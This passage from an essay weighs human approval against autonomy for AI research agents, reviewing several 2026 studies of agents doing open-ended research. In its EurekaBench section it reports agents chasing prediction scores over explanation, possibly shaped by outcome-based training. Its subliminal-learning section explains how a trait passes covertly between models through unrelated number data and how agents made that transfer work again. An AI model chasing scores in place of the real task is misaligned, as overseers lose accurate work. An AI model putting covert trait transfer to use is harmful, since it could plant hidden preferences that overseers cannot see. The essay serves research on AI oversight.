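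But such a laboratory could also test all 30 candidates, so nobody would need to guess which five were best. The overseer could approve the whole list after checking it for danger, and a good drug would no longer be missed because of an unfair rejection. Automation would be harder to combine with human approval when the experiments are quick. If a measurement takes an hour, a three-hour review would take up 75% of the total time, and scientists in a hurry would be tempted to drop it.

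Guo, Di and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous scientific discovery*, expect people to keep framing problems and making critical judgements while AI explores and runs experiments. Google's plans for Co-Scientist might go further. Gottweis and colleagues suggest connecting it to an automated laboratory in a closed loop and training it with reinforcement learning on feedback from people and experiments. It might then no longer have to wait for a scientist to choose each experiment.

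## AI agents left to do open-ended research: does freedom from approval bring novelty?

Critics of stepwise approval say that it stops an AI from exploring. This suggests that an AI should explore well without it, although other obstacles to discovery may remain. But if agents working without approval rarely propose anything a cautious overseer would refuse, approval limits exploration less than critics fear. In 2026, several research teams gave AI agents open-ended questions and let them decide how to proceed. None of the teams trained its agents on approval, so these experiments are relevant to approval at the time of action, not approval during training.

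### A research community of AI agents

The Station is a software environment in which a few AI agents do research with no central coordinator. They choose their own topics, run experiments, write to each other and publish papers in a shared archive. Each agent acts once per time step, or "tick". A new agent works alone for its first 20 ticks and has to leave by its 150th, but it can pass its notes to a successor. *The Station* (2025) reports that agents in the first version devised a new way to combine gene-activity data from single cells, using an idea from a separate field.

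In August 2026, the Station's agents attempted 12 problems that ask for mathematical objects with special properties, plus two case studies. They got results new to the literature on five of the problems, including a better lower bound for one that Erdős posed. Another result was a set of new arrangements in which 604 equal spheres touch a central one in 11 dimensions, matching a record that other AI agents had set by May. The Station's agents also had occasional "holidays", when they put their work aside and answered random prompts meant to encourage open-ended thought.

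So agents can find new things when nobody approves their steps. But these problems, like the Navier–Stokes problem, had checkable results, and a human checkpoint would have added little. *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports that another autonomous system found new lower bounds, which anyone can check, for the touching-spheres problem in 19 dimensions.

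The Station's designers then tried questions with no score to guide the agents. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave the agents the main questions from three recent neural network papers. They hid the papers, turned off web access and counted how many of the original findings the agents rediscovered with evidence. Each run had six agents (three using Gemini 3.1 Pro, two using Claude Opus 4.8 and one using GPT-5.5) and lasted 300 ticks.

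| Question | Findings the Station recovered | Best result from another system |
|---|---|---|
| Does a network trained on a box-pushing game plan ahead? | 75.8% | 19.2% |
| Do a language model's outputs have a simple underlying structure? | 70.4% | 37.0% |
| How does a network with a memory represent time? | 41.9% | 11.1% |

The other systems used the same models but followed a fixed procedure or one controlling agent's instructions. This looks like evidence that freedom helps, though Du and Chung don't claim so, because the systems also differed in other ways. Some of the papers may have been in the models' training data, but that would have helped the other systems too.

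### An AI supervisor that refuses changes of direction

In the October experiment, one agent became the Supervisor, and the other agents still needed its approval. Each had to send it a research proposal and commit to the topic for at least 60 ticks. The Supervisor was instructed to approve almost any reasonable proposal, but to "reject almost all early Pivot Requests". An agent that hit bugs or negative results had to keep working on the same topic unless continuing was impossible, for example because essential software was missing.

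Every 50 ticks, each agent also had to review its own work while posing as an outside human expert. GPT-5.5 wrote all of these reviews, whichever model the agent normally used. For one prompt, the agent had to judge whether it had a plan for at least the next 60 ticks or was just reacting to its latest results, and to write a plan with milestones and ways to recover from failure. For another, it had to judge whether it was hopping recklessly between topics or was stuck on one hopeless method. One review led an agent to switch from studying how the game-playing network represents walls, which never move, to studying how it represents the boxes it has to push.

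When Du and Chung removed both the Supervisor and the reviews, the agents recovered 57.9% of the 11 findings on the planning question, down from 75.8%. They also changed topic sooner and built less on their earlier results. This was one question with three runs per version, and we can't tell whether losing the Supervisor or losing the reviews mattered.

This gives only limited support to stepwise approval, because the Supervisor did almost the opposite of what critics expect a cautious overseer to do. It let agents start nearly anything and stopped them from giving up, much as a long HHMI appointment protects a scientist whose first idea fails. The rule against giving up could also do harm when a surprising result suggests a different line of research. Krebs would have found it harder to reach glutamine if he had needed permission for each change of subject.

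A person could easily have done the Supervisor's job, since five agents that each make a new proposal every 60 ticks make at most 25 in a run. Human judgement might also have improved the choice of topics. One author of the planning paper rated the 24 agent proposals that didn't overlap with the paper's findings, and gave 18 of them 1 or 2 out of 5 because they focused on minor details. An overseer with the same taste could have saved the agents a lot of work. But this author already had an answer to the question and may have undervalued other ways to answer it.

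Du and Chung compare the agents to someone who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. On the memory question, the agents often worked on making the network remember more, which gave them a number to improve, and neglected how it forgets. They had recovered an average of 61.2% of the findings across the three questions after 100 ticks, and only 62.7% after 300. They stayed with their topics longer than the freer agents did, but most of that persistence didn't lead to the deeper findings.

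### One new finding and several independent ones

The agents also worked on two questions for which Du and Chung had no paper for comparison. The first was about subliminal learning, in which one language model passes a trait to another through unrelated data. For example, a model that prefers cats writes lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers starts to prefer cats too. The training works through a small add-on to the second model. The agents found that the trait stopped transferring when the add-on was too large, and that attaching it only to the first half of the model's layers restored the transfer.

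Du and Chung believe the repair was new. They confirmed that it worked with five animals, and in one test it raised the second model's preference for eagles from 2.8% to 64.8%. Human researchers had independently reported the effect of the add-on's size, in work published after the agents' training data ended. Later work showed that this effect disappears with enough data and a suitable learning rate for each size. A human reviewer might not have caught the problem, since human experts had published the same pattern.

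The second question was why models that interpret images describe things that aren't there. The agents proposed halving part of the output of a model's last two layers, which raised one model's score on a small test from 28 to 35 out of 40. On 1,000 new examples, that model's score rose only from 88.4% to 89.2%, though another model gained 12.7 percentage points. The idea was sound, and other researchers had independently reached a similar one, but the first test greatly exaggerated its benefit for that first model. An overseer could have asked for a larger test without knowing why the idea worked.

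### Ambitious ideas dropped within ten hours

For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, a team from Princeton University, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere used tougher judges (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The team took two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public, and gave each paper's main question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, further credit for computing, and full web access. The original authors then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

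| Criterion | First paper | Second paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 | 1 |

Both scores were clear rejections. The graders knew an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches, and two papers is a very small sample. But neither agent lacked ideas. Originality was the first paper's best mark and tied for the second paper's best. The agents did all the engineering without help, and their initial proposals were close to the directions the original authors had taken.

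They then gave up their most ambitious targets within the first ten of 144 hours, on the basis of tests with small, hand-picked or artificial data. A weak test should hardly change anyone's mind. Suppose that an idea has a 50% chance of being right, and that a test would detect a real effect only 30% of the time and report a false one 5% of the time. After a negative result, the chance that the idea is right is still

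$$\frac{0.5\times0.7}{0.5\times0.7+0.5\times0.95}\approx42\%.$$

An agent that drops an idea after one test like this will discard 70% of its correct ideas. In the immunology laboratory, Ellen's group leader guarded against the same mistake by insisting on a positive control, so that a blank result would be informative.

In these two projects, the agents rejected their own original ideas, as critics expect an overseer to do. A person who looked at the work after ten hours would probably have approved of those ideas, and could have refused to let the agents abandon them on such thin evidence. Six half-hour reviews, one a day, would have taken about 2% of the available time.

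Advice from reviewers who couldn't stop the work might not have been enough to correct it. The agents had instructions to send their drafts to AI reviewers. Over dozens of rounds, those reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the objections that the human graders made later. The agents responded by adding caveats but continued with weak approaches. They also finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent and hours to spare, even though their instructions encouraged them to use what was left.

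They therefore gave up good ideas too early and stayed with poor ones too long. The Station's rule against changing topic would help with the first mistake but make the second worse. Correcting both depends less on freedom than on having someone with the judgement to tell a good idea in difficulty from a bad one.

### How far AI ideas stray from their starting point

Two projects are too few to show whether AI agents generally stay close to existing work. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, examined 219,655 AI-generated research ideas from 12 fields. Each time, the AI received five related papers and had to propose something new. In most set-ups, it could also search for other papers available at the time.

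To measure how far an idea had moved, they used a model that turns a text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If $s_1$ to $s_5$ are the lists for the five starting papers and $v$ is the list for the new idea, the distance is

$$d=1-\frac{v\cdot c}{\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert c\rVert},\qquad c=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}s_i.$$

A distance of 0 means that the idea points in the same direction as the average of the starting papers. The AI ideas averaged 0.322, while later human papers that cited at least one of the five averaged 0.410. The AI ideas were also more alike, with an average distance of 0.554 between two ideas in the same research area, compared with 0.599 for human papers.

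Tang and Yang also listed the most common keywords in each field's papers from the following year and checked how many appeared in the AI ideas.

| Source of the ideas | Distance from the starting papers | Share of next year's common keywords |
|---|---|---|
| A single request to a model | 0.265 | 33.1% |
| ResearchAgent | 0.313 | 23.4% |
| AI Scientist | 0.320 | 32.8% |
| Co-Scientist | 0.328 | 28.2% |
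| Agent Laboratory | 0.382 | 25.0% |
| Later human papers | 0.410 | 36.5% |

Agent Laboratory, in which several agents discuss each idea, produced ideas almost as far from the starting papers as the human ones, so the set-up makes a large difference. But its ideas covered fewer of the following year's topics than those from a single request, which stayed closest to the starting papers. Distance alone may not be worth much, as novelty search showed when its robots wandered off through the gaps in a maze. Matching the following year's keywords is also an odd test of originality, because a really original idea might not be a common topic a year later.

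The comparison with human papers is somewhat unfair to the AI. A scientist may cite a paper only for a minor point in a study of something else, and that study would count as a distant follow-up. The AI started from all five papers, so its ideas were more likely to share their subject, even though its instructions encouraged it to go beyond them. This difference probably explains some of the gap.

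No overseer had rejected any of these ideas, so approval can't explain why they were so similar. Requiring approval wouldn't have made them more varied either, since an overseer can choose only from what the AI proposes. She could reduce the variety further by picking the most familiar ideas. She could increase it by asking the AI for proposals from another field, but then she would be directing the research as well as approving it.

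### Predicting well without explaining

Much of science aims to explain, and agents seem to be worse at explaining than at predicting. *EurekaBench* (Geng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) contains 26 research problems built with scientists from six fields, including astrophysics, neuroscience and chemistry. Each problem starts with a puzzling observation, such as different models of a fusion reactor predicting different power outputs under the same conditions. The agent can run experiments in a simulator for up to four hours, and then has to submit an explanation and a program that makes predictions from it.

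The program is scored on its predictions on new data. The scientists also wrote 306 yes-or-no questions about what a good explanation should reveal, and two AI judges decided which of these could be answered from each explanation. The judges separately checked whether the explanation contradicted basic assumptions of the field.

| Who explained | Predictive accuracy | Insight questions answered | Problems that failed the basic checks |
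|---|---|---|---|
| Human scientists | 48.8% | 69.7% | 0 of 26 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.4% | 42.4% | 15 of 26 |
| GPT 6 Astra | 47.4% | 29.4% | 10 of 26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 42.9% | 36.2% | 15 of 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.7% | 26.9% | 16 of 26 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 41.9% | 25.9% | 17 of 26 |

The best agents predicted almost as well as the scientists but explained much less. Geng and colleagues had told the agents that another scientist would judge both their insights and their predictions, so the agents had no reason to think only accuracy counted. The agents still treated the problems mostly as optimisation tasks and ran too few experiments designed to reduce their uncertainty.

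The human scores come from published research that took far longer than four hours, and the scientists drew some of the questions from that same research. The test also can't detect a novel discovery in the full sense, because experts wrote the questions in advance. An agent with a correct explanation that nobody had thought of might score badly. The Station's rediscovery score has the same weakness.

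A human checkpoint would probably have helped here. More than a third of even GPT 6 Astra's explanations failed the basic checks, and a specialist could often spot an explanation that breaks a basic assumption of her field. An overseer who insisted on steps she could understand would also have pushed the agents toward explanations and away from formulas that merely fit the data. That would rule out strategies that work for reasons nobody understands, but such strategies fail anyway when the goal is understanding.

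Outcome-based training, which critics of approval tend to prefer, may have led the agents to chase scores. Geng and colleagues didn't test this, and nobody has tried the same problems with a model trained on approval.

### Habits, instructions and stronger models

*What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) describes agents that were given no task. Their behaviour was consistent from run to run but differed between model families. The most likely source of these patterns is the models' training.

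Telling an agent to be original doesn't reliably overcome such habits. Every set-up that Tang and Yang tested included a request for novelty, and Agent Laboratory's instructions called for ideas "unlike anything seen before". *Fork-and-Flush* (2026) describes a more forceful attempt, in which the system copies an agent's unfinished work into several branches and tells two of them to pick a different approach, even if the results get worse for a while. Its designers nevertheless treat these two branches as interchangeable with the others, which suggests that the instruction made little difference.

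*Agentic Auto-Research is Fuzz Testing* (2026) attributes the problem to feedback. Fuzz testing looks for bugs by feeding a program huge numbers of inputs, and the better tools use the result of each input to choose the next. On this view, a research agent needs frequent signs of progress, and asking people or AI judges to rank more of its proposals doesn't address the problem. That fits the Station's success in mathematics, where the agents could measure each attempt. It doesn't help much with a question like how a network forgets, because someone still has to decide what counts as progress.

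Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of their projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures, so the problem was not limited to one model. But EurekaBench scores suggest that the newest models have improved somewhat. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 42.4% of the insight questions, compared with 26.9% for Claude Opus 4.8, the model used for the two rejected papers and for two of the Station's six agents. The gain in predictive accuracy was much smaller, at 4.7 percentage points. OpenAI's models improved less evenly. GPT-6 Astra failed the basic checks on 10 problems, compared with 17 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but answered only 3.5 percentage points more of the insight questions.

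Tang and Yang's results are harder to extend to newer models, because four of the five models they tested were small ones that anyone can download. The fifth, GPT-5.4, produced the ideas closest to the starting papers, with an average distance of 0.289. The smallest, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, produced the most distant ones, at 0.337. Greater ability evidently doesn't by itself make a model's ideas more distant, although a small model's distant ideas may just be less coherent.
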